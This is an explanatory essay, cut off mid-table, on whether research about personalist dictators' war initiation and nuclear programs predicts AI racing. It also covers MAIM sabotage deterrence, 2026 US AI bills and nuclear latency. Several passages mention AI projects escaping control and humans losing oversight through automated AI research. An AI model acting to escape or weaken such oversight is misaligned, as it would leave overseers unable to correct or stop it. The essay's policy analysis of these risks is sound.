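# How decisions to race toward dangerous AI differ from decisions to start wars or build nuclear weapons

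## What did research on wars and bomb programs find, and what would it take to apply it to AI?

Political scientists have long asked whether a country's form of government affects how dangerous it is to others. For decades they mostly compared democracies with all other governments, but since the early 2000s they have increasingly compared dictatorships with one another. Personalist regimes stand out in this research. These are dictatorships in which one person controls policy, appointments and the security forces, and no party or military body can hold that person to account. Iraq under Saddam Hussein and North Korea under the Kim family are standard examples. Personalist regimes start more military disputes than democracies do, and they pursue nuclear weapons more often.

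Dangerous AI is AI whose failure, loss of control or misuse could cause a catastrophe. AI racing means developing or deploying more capable AI faster, or with less safety work, than an actor would choose if it had no rivals. A company is racing if it cuts its testing short because a competitor is about to release a model, but not if it moves fast because it wants the product. If personalist rulers are quicker to start wars and seek nuclear weapons, we might expect them to race harder toward dangerous AI too. Whether the evidence supports that expectation depends on what researchers measured and on why the pattern exists.

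### Which dictatorships start military disputes

The central study of conflict is *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), by the political scientist Jessica Weeks. It sorts dictatorships into four types by whether people inside the regime can punish or remove the leader, and whether those in power are civilians or military officers. In a machine, such as the Soviet Union after Stalin, a civilian elite can remove the leader. In a junta, such as Argentina's in 1982, military officers can. The other two types are personalist, which means nobody inside the regime can remove the leader. A boss is a personalist leader who is a civilian, like Stalin or Saddam Hussein, and a strongman is one with a military background.

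The study's outcome, war initiation, means being the first state to threaten, display or use military force in a dispute. Few such disputes become full wars. Each observation covers an ordered pair of countries in a single year between 1946 and 1999 and records whether the first country started a dispute with the second. Using pairs lets the analysis account for distance, trade and shared interests between the two countries, which strongly predict conflict. To classify the regimes, Weeks relied largely on information that Barbara Geddes, a specialist in authoritarian politics, had gathered about who held power in each dictatorship.

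Weeks extended the work in a 2014 book, *Dictators at War and Peace*. The table gives the size of each group and the main comparisons, as reported in an exchange about the book (Reiter, Downes and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7*).

| Type | Who can remove the leader | Country-years | Disputes started, compared with democracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Civilian elites | 627 | No difference |
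| Junta | Military officers | 294 | More |
| Boss | Nobody; the leader is a civilian | 548 | More |
| Strongman | Nobody; the leader has a military background | 584 | More, and the most of the four |

Surprisingly, the first row shows that civilian dictatorships start no more conflicts than democracies do when they have strong elite audiences, meaning insiders who can hold the leader to account. This suggests that a country can be cautious about force without elections. It may be enough that the leader has colleagues who dislike risky wars and can end the leader's career for starting one.

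The book's coverage is a weak point. Alex Weisiger, one of the reviewers in the exchange, counted 1,446 country-years of stable dictatorship that belong to none of the four types, mostly in monarchies, and another 1,475 of new or unstable regimes. The four types together make up 2,053, or about two-fifths of the total. Many of the uncoded cases could plausibly be machines, since Iran's leaders answer to senior clerics and Gulf kings have to watch their own relatives. The book leaves open whether machines would still look like democracies if those countries were included. Weeks agreed that this needed checking and referred to new data that Geddes and two colleagues were then collecting. Weisiger also noticed that communist governments account for 387 of the 627 machine years, so the machines' patience might come from Marxist confidence about the direction of history rather than from accountability.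 His own preliminary test went against this idea, because non-communist machines, such as Mexico under its long-ruling Institutional Revolutionary Party, accounted for most of the result.

Alexander Downes objected that the theory mostly leaves out the army. He argued that a machine is restrained only where civilians control the armed forces. In 1931 Japan's Kwantung Army provoked a war in Manchuria against the prime minister's orders, and under the constitution of 1889 the military could bring down any cabinet by withdrawing its minister. Officers with that power can remove a leader for being too peaceful. Weeks replied that the classification depends on the audience, whether the leader is an officer or a civilian, which makes Japan a junta by 1937. But Weeks had coded Japan in 1931 as a machine, and conceded that the case shows how hard it is to fit real governments into four categories.

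Other researchers have run into the same difficulty. Siverson and Johnson (2016), in *Trigger-happy?*, compared Weeks's classification with an earlier one by Brian Lai and Dan Slater that uses the same four labels. In the years both cover, Weeks classifies 105 leaders as juntas and Lai and Slater classify 50, but they agree on only 16. They agree much more on military rule in general, where they share 121 cases. Siverson and Johnson then measured how soon new leaders started their first dispute. Only the military categories stood out, with strongmen the fastest. Civilian bosses did not start disputes significantly sooner. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that unchecked power alone explains the difference, since a boss is as unchecked as a strongman. Something about soldiers, or about the way they come to power, seems to matter too.

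### Which governments pursue the bomb

Researchers studying nuclear weapons had meanwhile concluded that regime type hardly matters, because study after study found that democracies and dictatorships sought the bomb at similar rates. In *Making it Personal*, Way and Weeks (2012) argued that this comparison hid the effect of regime type because it grouped personalist regimes with dictatorships that behave much as democracies do. Their draft uses data from 1946 to 2009 that show, for each country in each year, whether the government was pursuing a nuclear weapon. They drop a country from the data once it has one.

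They measured personal rule, for the years up to 1999, with an index of eight questions. Four concern offices and the ruling party:

- whether access to high office depends on the leader's personal favor
- whether the leader chooses most members of the party's top committee
- whether country specialists regard that committee as a rubber stamp
- whether the successor or heir comes from the first leader's own family, clan, tribe or ethnic minority

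The other four concern armed force:

- whether the leader personally controls the security forces
- whether the leader has disrupted the normal military hierarchy or created new forces loyal to him
- whether the regime has killed, jailed or exiled dissenting officers, or officers from other regions or ethnic groups
- whether a leader who came from the military has shut the officer corps out of most decisions

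Stalin and Mao count as personalist on this index, but Khrushchev does not. For later years, the draft uses an updated list of regimes that does not include the underlying answers.

The choice of control variables is the most distinctive part of the design. Earlier studies put many possible causes of proliferation into one model, including a country's alliances and its record of conflict. Way and Weeks objected that regime type itself shapes some of these. Their analogy comes from labor economics: a researcher who wants to know how much education raises pay should not hold occupation constant, because education raises pay partly by changing people's occupations. Personalist rule likewise produces disputes, and disputes may make a bomb more attractive. So the main models leave out the dispute record and use the number of neighboring states as a measure of how dangerous a country's surroundings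 are, since no dictator's style of rule decides how many neighbors the country has. (Adding the omitted variables as a check did not remove the result.)

In the January 2012 draft, personalist regimes spent 7 percent of their years pursuing a bomb, against 2.1 percent for all other regimes. Those figures use an updated version of program dates that Sonali Singh and Way had compiled; with a rival set of dates, the figures are 5.4 and 2.7 percent. *Making It Personal*, the published article (Way and Weeks 2014), still concludes that personalist regimes are substantially more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and reports that this holds across different sets of program dates. With controls, the smallest of the draft's four main estimates on the Singh and Way dates puts the odds that a personalist regime is pursuing a bomb in a given year at nearly five times those of other regimes. Other dictatorships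 do not differ significantly from democracies, the same split as in the dispute data.

A share of years can mislead, however, because a government that tries and fails for decades adds more years of pursuit than one that succeeds quickly. Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016) reports that personalist dictators are more likely to pursue the bomb but less likely to get it. Libya alone contributes more than thirty years. Way and Weeks therefore also estimated the chance that a country without a program starts one in a given year, and found it to be about two and a half to three times as high for personalist regimes as for others. That estimate rests on only 17 program starts, and in the simplest model it falls short of the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. The direction of the finding is fairly secure, but its exact size is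 uncertain and could shift if a few countries were recoded.

### Five explanations for one pattern

The studies of wars and bomb programs found similar patterns, but they offer several explanations at once. Hein Goemans made this complaint about Weeks's book in the exchange among Reiter and colleagues. In Weeks's theory, what leaders gain by winning, what they lose by fighting, what they lose if defeated and how likely they are to win all vary with regime type, so comparing regimes cannot show which of these moves a leader. The bomb study has a similar limit. Way and Weeks chose not to control for the consequences of personalist rule, so they estimated its total effect, which combines every path from regime to bomb. This is the study's main strength, because it is the right design for testing whether personalist regimes seek the bomb more often. But it helps much less in explaining why they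 do, and what to expect in AI depends on the reason.

At least five mechanisms could produce the pattern. The simplest is that nobody can stop the leader. Most rulers need the agreement of other people or bodies, which political scientists call veto players, before they can change a policy. A personalist dictator faces few or none. Way and Weeks cite North Korea, which spent heavily on its nuclear program while large numbers of its people starved in the 1990s. By one estimate it was later spending $700 million a year on nuclear weapons, close to 2 percent of its economy. A finance ministry or party committee with any independence might have objected.

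Who becomes a personalist ruler may matter as much as what that ruler can get away with. Weeks argues that personalist regimes tend to select leaders whose personal characteristics make them readier to use force. Military officers learn through training to regard force as a routine option and to distrust diplomacy. Because this mechanism depends on what leaders want, it would still operate to some degree if the same person faced a strong parliament.

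The regime-security motive applies more readily to bombs than to disputes. Dictators fear foreign intervention, but a capable army, the usual defense, is dangerous to them because capable generals can stage coups. For this reason, Saddam Hussein restricted communication even between senior officers, which greatly weakened his army's ability to fight. A nuclear weapon also deters invaders, but the scientists who develop it work in secret and command no troops. The Wilson Center's *Nuclear Weapons in International Politics* notes that two dictators who ended their nuclear programs later lost both their regimes and their lives. Because the motive is to protect the ruler, and not necessarily the country, it matters less to democratic governments, whose leaders can lose office and safely go home.

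Bad information could have similar effects even when a ruler isn't ambitious. Goemans suggested that personalist rulers are so isolated, and so surrounded by flatterers, that they may never hear evidence against their beliefs about an opponent. Such rulers start fights that better-informed ones would avoid. By contrast, in the book's case study of North Vietnam, a machine, leaders consulted widely during the war and, in Weeks's account, chose better policies because of it.

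Finally, a personalist ruler may have little to fear from failure, since bosses and strongmen usually stay in office after a defeat that would remove the leader of a machine. Weak punishment is different from a lack of checks, although in Weeks's theory the same audience supplies both checks and punishment. A check blocks a decision before anyone carries it out, while punishment comes afterward and restrains only a leader who expects it and believes the outcome will be clear enough for others to assign blame.

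Each of the five has a separate test for AI below, because some can hold when others don't. For example, a ruler might face no veto players at home and still have no reason to think advanced AI would keep foreign armies away.

### What it takes to carry a finding over to AI

Weeks generally classes China after 1976 as a machine. In his introduction to the exchange, Dan Reiter reasoned that a machine regime in China would be unlikely to start dangerous disputes over Taiwan or the South China Sea, which is the kind of inference policymakers want. The evidence comes from military disputes, so it does not support the further prediction that China will race toward dangerous AI no harder than a democracy would. The label may also be out of date, since the data end around 2000 and Xi Jinping came to power in 2012, but even an accurate label would not support that prediction.

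Applying a finding about nuclear weapons to AI is sound only if the mechanism that produced the finding also works in AI, and a correlation does not reveal its mechanism. If the whole gap between 7 and 2.1 percent came from the regime-security motive, it would reappear in AI only if advanced AI protected rulers in something like the way a warhead does. If the gap came from the absence of veto players, it would reappear wherever a ruler sets the pace of AI work and other people would slow it if they had the power. Both explanations fit the nuclear data equally well, but they lead to different forecasts about AI.

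Research on economic growth shows the same split between regimes as research on disputes and bomb programs, but the causes may differ. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu found that institutionalized dictatorships grow at rates statistically indistinguishable from those of democracies, while personalist ones grow more slowly. They attribute the slower growth to some combination of low private investment, poor provision of public goods and conflict. Low private investment does not explain why a ruler threatens a neighbor, and it would tend to slow a country's AI development, because private money pays for much of the work. The same correlation can therefore have different causes in different fields, and those causes can have opposite effects on whether a country races toward dangerous AI.

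Three conditions have to hold before the war and bomb findings support a prediction about AI racing.

Applying this research to AI would first require a comparable choice. In the dispute data, someone issues a threat or orders troops to move on a known date. Bomb programs unfold more slowly, but Singh and Way could still assign each one a first year of active pursuit, such as 1970 for Libya and 1980 for North Korea. AI racing is a matter of degree. A developer that cuts two weeks from its safety tests to beat a competitor has raced a little, and no head of government may have decided anything. A theory about which leaders say yes is hard to apply if nobody ever faces a clear yes-or-no choice.

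Applying these findings to AI also requires a comparable decision-maker. All eight questions in the Way and Weeks index concern a national leader's hold over a party, a state and an army. But private firms build most of the leading AI systems, so the person who sets the pace may be a chief executive, who answers to a board, investors and customers and does not control a secret police force. Regime type could still matter through what a government orders, funds or forbids, but that influence is less direct than the kind examined in the dispute and bomb studies, and neither study measured it.

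The third condition is comparable payoffs, meaning that a ruler stands to gain and lose similar things from AI as from wars and bomb programs. A state that wins a dispute gains at its opponent's expense, and a working bomb protects the ruler who owns it by frightening others. A catastrophic AI accident, however, could harm the ruler who hurried as well as the rivals who did not. The five mechanisms depend on this condition to very different degrees. The regime-security motive depends on it completely, because the motive disappears if AI offers the ruler no protection. Bad information depends on it much less, because a ruler who hears only good news can misjudge the safety of a laboratory's work as easily as the strength of a foreign army. If a mechanism fails one of these conditions, the record of wars and bomb programs no longer provides evidence, through that mechanism, that personalist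 rulers would be worse custodians of AI than anyone else, but this does not show that they would be safe ones.

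## Is there a moment at which anyone decides to race?

One objection to applying the findings on wars and bomb programs to AI is that AI has no equivalent of the order to attack. Capability grows in small steps, such as a larger cluster of chips, a better training method or a shorter round of testing, and no single step is the choice to race.

The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, add that the supposed race has no finish line. The US government's AI Action Plan compares AI to the space race, which had a clear end point, the moon. Arbel and Tokson expect AI capabilities to keep accumulating and any lead to be lost soon because knowledge leaks. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it revealed little about its methods. But the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model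 four months later. Arbel and Tokson consider one possible exception, an AI system good enough at AI research to improve itself, which might keep widening its developer's lead. They doubt that this lead would last either, since returns usually diminish and chips and electricity would still limit growth.

But a race without a finish line can still involve a decision to race. The nuclear arms race had no finish line, yet in January 1950 President Truman directed the Atomic Energy Commission to pursue the hydrogen bomb, after the commission's scientific advisers had recommended against it. Arbel and Tokson give good reasons to think that racing brings less benefit than its advocates expect, but leaders can still decide to race when it isn't worthwhile.

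### Some wars and bomb programs also came by steps

Many wars also began without the single clear choice that the objection assumes. The United States had under a thousand military advisers in South Vietnam when John F. Kennedy became president and about 16,000 when he died. In August 1964 Congress authorized Lyndon Johnson to use force. He began sustained bombing in March 1965, landed marines the same month, and in July announced an increase from 75,000 troops to 125,000. Historians still argue over which of these steps took the country to war. But Johnson's advisers debated the July increase before he approved it, and George Ball, the under secretary of state, opposed it. Although the war grew gradually, the president still faced proposals he could have rejected.

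The crisis of July 1914 moved faster but had the same structure. Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on July 23 and declared war on July 28. Tsar Nicholas II approved the general mobilization of Russia's army on July 29, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the German emperor, and ordered it again the next day. No single government chose the world war that followed, but we know who signed each order and roughly when.

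Dating the start of a bomb program is often harder. India's prime minister allowed scientists to study a nuclear explosive in 1964, a successor approved building one in 1972, and India tested it in 1974 and called the test peaceful. Work on weapons the armed forces could use came later. A researcher who needs a single starting year has to pick one of these dates, and the choice affects the results. This is one reason Way and Weeks got different figures from different sets of program dates.

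Gradual change does not by itself rule out the comparison. Conflict researchers deal with it by dating a dispute from its first hostile step, even if that step is only a threat. A similar rule for AI would need decision points, meaning identifiable moments when named people choose whether to go ahead.

Even when there is such a moment, whether an executive who approves a training run is racing depends on why they approved it. A general who orders an invasion, by contrast, has used force whatever the reason. Outsiders may therefore know about the executive's decision without knowing whether it was a decision to race.

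### Six possible decision points

The table lists six choices that might play the part of an order to attack.

| Decision | Who decides | Can outsiders see it? | Is it reversible? | Do war and bomb findings apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launching a national crash program | Head of government, with whoever controls the budget | Usually, through spending and construction | Yes, but rivals may already have responded | Fairly well, since it resembles starting a bomb program |
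| Authorizing a very large training run | Company executives | Partly; they can see the data center but not the plan | Yes, the company can stop the run | Poorly |
| Handing AI research over to AI | Research managers, a little at a time | Hardly at all | Less so as people lose the ability to check the work | Poorly, unless a law sets a threshold |
| Releasing a model, or adopting it for military use | Executives for release, defense officials for military use | Release yes, military use only partly | Yes for a model the company hosts, no for one anybody can download | Partly, where a government decides |
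| Loosening a safety rule | Executives or a government, depending on whose rule it is | Only if the rule was public | On paper | Partly |
| Sabotaging or attacking a rival's project | Head of government | An open attack yes, a covert one perhaps not | No | Directly, if the force is open |

Starting a national crash program would be the closest equivalent to deciding to build the bomb. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at essentially all mental work. A president would have to back such a program and Congress would have to fund it, so it would be clear who made the decision and when. The findings on bomb programs apply better here than those on disputes, because the program would build a capability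 without itself threatening anyone with force. But even the Manhattan Project grew in stages, from a small uranium committee in 1939 to President Roosevelt's approval in 1941 and the army's takeover in 1942.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues against an AI Manhattan Project. It expects rivals to notice a project of that size and resist it, because a rival that took the project's aims seriously could not accept its success. If this is right, canceling the project later might not undo the response. China, for example, might keep a program it had started in reply.

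Governments are much less involved in training runs. A company's executives decide how much computing power to commit, and they would commit much of it even without foreign competition, because better models earn money. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report their largest runs to the government. President Trump rescinded it as one of his first acts in office, which removed a step at which officials would have learned of the executives' choice. The research on dictators is of little help in understanding chief executives, and who controls the companies is a large, separate question.

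The incrementalism objection is strongest when companies hand AI research over to AI. Engineers might first accept a model's suggestions, then let it run experiments, and later let it choose which experiments to run. Each change saves time and looks sensible, and nobody needs to approve the whole series. *Superintelligence Strategy* also warns that people could lose control of AI through many small decisions. Going back gets harder too, because a team that has stopped doing the work gradually loses the skill to check it. Arbel and Tokson think a lasting lead might be possible only with self-improving AI, so the step that least resembles an order to race may also have the highest stakes.

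Release is easier to observe, because a company picks a day and the public can then use the model. The company can later withdraw the model if it runs only on the company's own computers, but not if the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to copy.

Military adoption brings in officials whose job is to think about rivals. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the integration of AI into a range of military systems, arguing that speed wins. Arbel and Tokson report that he also said "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the match between what an AI system does and what people want. This comes very close to the definition of AI racing, since a named official accepted a safety risk because of a competitor. It still differs from starting a war, because a military can adopt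 an AI system without threatening anyone.

Loosening a safety rule can be even clearer evidence of racing, because the rule records how careful an organization meant to be. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. The new version allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company that used such a clause would be citing a rival's release as its reason. Findings about veto players, those who can block a change, could apply here. But a developer with no written rule can cut its testing without deciding to loosen a rule, so a tally of loosened rules would miss the least careful developers and count against those that had made promises.

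### An attack on a rival's AI project

Attacking a rival's project is the one case on the list that needs no analogy with war, because a government that bombs a data center in another country is using military force. Publicly threatening to bomb it, or sending warships to make the threat believable, also counts as a dispute. Weeks's finding therefore applies directly, and other things equal, a personalist leader should be more likely than a democratic one to act first.

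Even here, the evidence has limits. The dispute data cover open acts by official forces, so a computer virus that quietly spoiled a training run would probably not appear in them, yet a cautious government would try covert sabotage first. The United States and China also both have nuclear weapons, while most of the pairs of countries behind Weeks's estimates did not, and fear of nuclear retaliation might restrain every type of leader.

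Attacks on nuclear facilities suggest a third limit. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Democracies carried out these strikes, the best-known ones meant to stop another country from getting a dangerous technology. This suggests that a pattern found across all disputes may not hold for preventive ones. Israel accounts for most of the cases, however, so they do not show that democracies in general are more inclined to such strikes. Iraq in 1981 was also a standard example of a personalist regime, so regime type may predict who becomes a target as well as who attacks.

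Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have built a theory of deterrence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), around attacks of this kind. Suppose one state starts a project that could give it lasting superiority over everyone else, or could escape its control. A rival that learned of the project would find either outcome unacceptable and try to disrupt the work. It might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, move on to open ones, and finally strike the power supply or the data centers. The first state can foresee this, so it holds back. Its rival is in the same position, so neither makes a bid for dominance. The three expect this situation to arise by default, since AI projects are easy to sabotage and states already have the means.

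MAIM is named in imitation of mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. But a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after it is attacked, whereas a state enforcing MAIM would attack a country that had so far only trained a model. Enforcing MAIM with open force would therefore mean starting a war, and the research on dictators bears on who would do it. *Superintelligence Strategy* responds to the charge that it recommends such attacks by stating that MAIM describes a dynamic that may soon exist, much as Cold War analysts described nuclear deterrence without favoring nuclear war. The paper also suggests ways to make that dynamic more stable, such as telling rivals in advance how a confrontation would escalate and building data centers far from cities.

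A threat like this may be hard to use as a deterrent if AI advances by small steps. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of strategic options and research questions, argues that deterrence needs clear red lines, and that states must be able to monitor them and connect them to the activity they want to prevent. The most likely candidates each fail one of these requirements. A rival can see a huge data center, but companies build those for ordinary business. Fully automated AI research would be much more alarming, but it happens on a company's internal computers, where rivals would struggle to monitor it. A defender of MAIM could answer that a vague line still deters, because a careful rival will stay well short of it. That works less well with a ruler who hears only welcome news and may misjudge where the line is.

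According to the same survey, security would have to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage projects. It is hard to see why a developer would stop improving its defenses at that point, and a project that became truly secure would escape the threat of sabotage.

A threat also has to be believable. Destroying data centers would escalate tensions between the United States and China far beyond their current level, and according to the survey, even past sabotage typically happened in wartime. The findings on regimes also imply that MAIM would work best for the rulers most likely to strike by mistake, because the leaders most willing to use force make the most credible threats.

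One successful attack would only delay a project. Methods spread through papers, staff and stolen data, so destroying a building leaves most of the knowledge intact, and the attacker would have to strike again when the project recovered. Arbel and Tokson also fear that a government that believed its rival was close to a decisive weapon might strike at once, perhaps with nuclear weapons, rather than wait and be at its mercy. Political scientists treat this kind of preventive war as a commitment problem, because the rising state cannot credibly promise to restrain itself later. MAIM seems better at explaining why states would be tempted to attack than at showing that they would not need to.

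### Laws can create decision points

If AI development lacks a moment of choice, a government can add one by requiring permission. The United States did something like this in the summer of 2026 without passing a law. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on AI. According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to the most advanced models for up to 30 days before trusted partners received them. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

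In practice, the government soon intervened in releases. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI, at the government's request, limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and on July 8 the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that a president can approve or hold back models in secret, and so could favor one company over another. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, as Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*, so outsiders could see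 when the government approved a release but not what standard it had applied.

By early December, members of Congress had proposed three substantial bills that would give such decisions a legal basis. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table is based on the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

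| | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Sen. Adam Schiff | Rep. Lori Trahan | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | Developer needs approval | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | Model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
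| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | Regulator can require them |
| Republican sponsor | No | No | Yes (Maloy) |

The MONITOR Act would come closest to creating an order that someone has to sign. It would make developers wait for the regulator's approval, whereas under the other two bills officials have to step in to stop a model. Every release of an advanced model would therefore produce a dated decision, and researchers could ask what they ask about wars, such as who made the decision, who could have blocked it and whether a foreign rival was part of the argument. Hashim and colleagues remark that the bill would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

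A requirement that applies at release would not cover a company that trained a dangerous model and used it for its own research without ever offering it to the public. The SAFE AI Act would cover more, because evaluators would test models before companies deployed them even internally. The regulator could also require a company to keep the growth of its models' capabilities within set limits and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. It would add a threshold to the automation of research, the process that otherwise has the fewest, because managers who wanted to hand the next part of the work to AI would have to check whether the law allowed it.

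Such a threshold means little if the regulator cannot tell when a company has crossed it. Commenting on a different proposal in June, the Institute for Security and Technology observed in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that a release requirement constrains developers only as far as CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, has the staff and tools to keep up with every major release. Because there are roughly five leading developers, the institute thought government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, which favors SAFE's approach over the one in MONITOR and FRONTIER.

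Another bill deals with reversibility, since a decision to stop is only possible if somebody can carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026).

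None of these bills is law. Schiff's office announced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft that its sponsors first published as an outline on November 19. Beyer said in the announcement that they were still seeking comments on the text (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

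The FRONTIER Act has the longest history. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original in July with Trahan among the cosponsors. It aimed to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. Opinion in Congress seems to have moved quickly on overriding state AI laws, since a Senate draft described in September would still have done so (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

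Congress has been slow to vote on AI bills. Eleven cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again. Democrats will then control Congress, and the law firm WilmerHale expects more congressional oversight of AI companies in the coming year (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if the bill became law in January 2027, those measures would not begin until the middle of 2028.

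## Is nuclear latency a closer comparison than a bomb program?

AI development mostly lacks decisions that can be dated, though a licensing law could create them. Nuclear technology also has a stage at which capability grows without anyone deciding to build a weapon. Political scientists say a country has nuclear latency when it has the technology to build a nuclear weapon fairly quickly but has not built one. Japan reached this position by developing an electricity industry. It has never had a nuclear bomb, but in 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that it could make at least a crude one within a year.

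Nuclear latency looks more like AI development than the Manhattan Project does. AI companies also improve a technology for commercial reasons, and a government could later put it to military use. If latency is the better comparison, we can learn more from the many countries that came close to a bomb than from the few that rushed to build one.

### How a civilian industry comes close to a bomb

To get a usable nuclear weapon, a country has to obtain material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, make a bomb from it, and fit the bomb to a missile or aircraft. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann writes in *Influence Without Arms* (2024) that obtaining the material is by far the hardest step. Countries have used two materials, highly enriched uranium and plutonium, and a civilian nuclear industry can produce both.

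About one in every 140 atoms of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Power reactors typically need uranium that is 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and weapons need about 90 percent. Suppose a plant starts with 140 atoms, one of them uranium-235. To reach 4 percent, it has to remove about 115 of the others, leaving 25. To get from there to 90 percent, it has to remove only about 24 more. A country that enriches uranium for reactor fuel has therefore done most of the work of making bomb material, and the same machines can do the rest.

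Plutonium forms inside uranium fuel while a reactor runs. A reprocessing plant dissolves the used fuel and separates the plutonium, which can then go into new fuel or into a bomb.

The book's opening chapter, *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, reports that eighteen countries have tried to develop centrifuges, and that the seven that succeeded took an average of fifteen years to build a large plant. Once a country has such a plant, the time it still needs is called its breakout time. *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, defines this as the time needed to produce 25 kilograms of uranium-235 at 90 percent purity. Assembling and delivering a weapon would take longer. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep Iran's breakout time at a year so that other governments could respond through diplomacy.

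Fuhrmann distinguishes two levels of nuclear latency. A country has partial latency if it can make bomb material only in laboratory quantities, too small for a weapon, as South Korea has done. Full latency requires a pilot or commercial plant, such as Japan's, that could make enough material for at least one bomb.

A government hedges when it deliberately keeps open the option of building a nuclear weapon while putting off the decision. A country can have full latency without hedging if it only wants fuel for its power stations, and outsiders would see the same plants either way. Japan shows how hard it is to judge a government's intention. It has ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty and admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and RSIS lists it among the countries with no intention of building a bomb. Fuhrmann counts it as a hedger, and a former defense minister,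 Satoshi Morimoto, has said that its latency helps to deter attack. Both descriptions can be true, since a hedger has not decided to build anything. In *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* (2024), the former US nonproliferation official Christopher Ford calls the concept real but slippery, with good reason.

### When latency brings influence and when it brings an attack

Fuhrmann and his research assistants worked with nuclear engineers to find every enrichment and reprocessing plant ever built, and identified about 250 sites in 33 countries. Lodgaard, who reviewed Fuhrmann's book for the *Journal of Peace Research*, writes that between 1939 and 2012 thirteen of these countries reached partial latency, ten reached full latency, and ten went on to build weapons. In almost every year, latent states outnumbered armed ones.

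A country that is able to build nuclear weapons can influence other governments without building any. In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country would build nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it, and added that whether this happened depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". Fuhrmann calls this deterrence by proliferation, because the attacker's punishment is that one more country has the bomb. A latent state can also threaten to build a weapon during a war and use it, or it can leave its enemies unsure whether it already has one.

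Kukoč's kind of threat works only if the country also makes a believable promise to stay unarmed as long as its rival holds back. A rival that expects the country to build a bomb anyway gains nothing by waiting, and has a reason to attack first or build a bomb of its own. This is why visible restraint matters so much in Fuhrmann's theory. A government can show restraint by complying with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and by avoiding work that only a bomb-maker would do, such as preparing a test site.

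Fuhrmann's *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (2025) defines a nuclear program as unrestrained when leaders have decided to build the bomb, the work is a high national priority with broad domestic support, and nobody intends to turn back.

To estimate the effects of latency, Fuhrmann studied pairs of rival countries from 1946 to 2010. In one test, he measured how similarly the two rivals voted at the United Nations, a common indicator of how well their foreign policies agree. Countries that build enrichment plants differ from other countries in wealth, alliances and enemies, so he used matching and weighting to make the pairs more comparable. He then used a method called difference-in-differences, which compared how much the similarity of the rivals' votes changed after one of them became latent with how much it changed over the same period in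 pairs where that did not happen. The table combines the results with the book's other main findings.

| Outcome | Latency with restraint | Latency without restraint |
|---|---|---|
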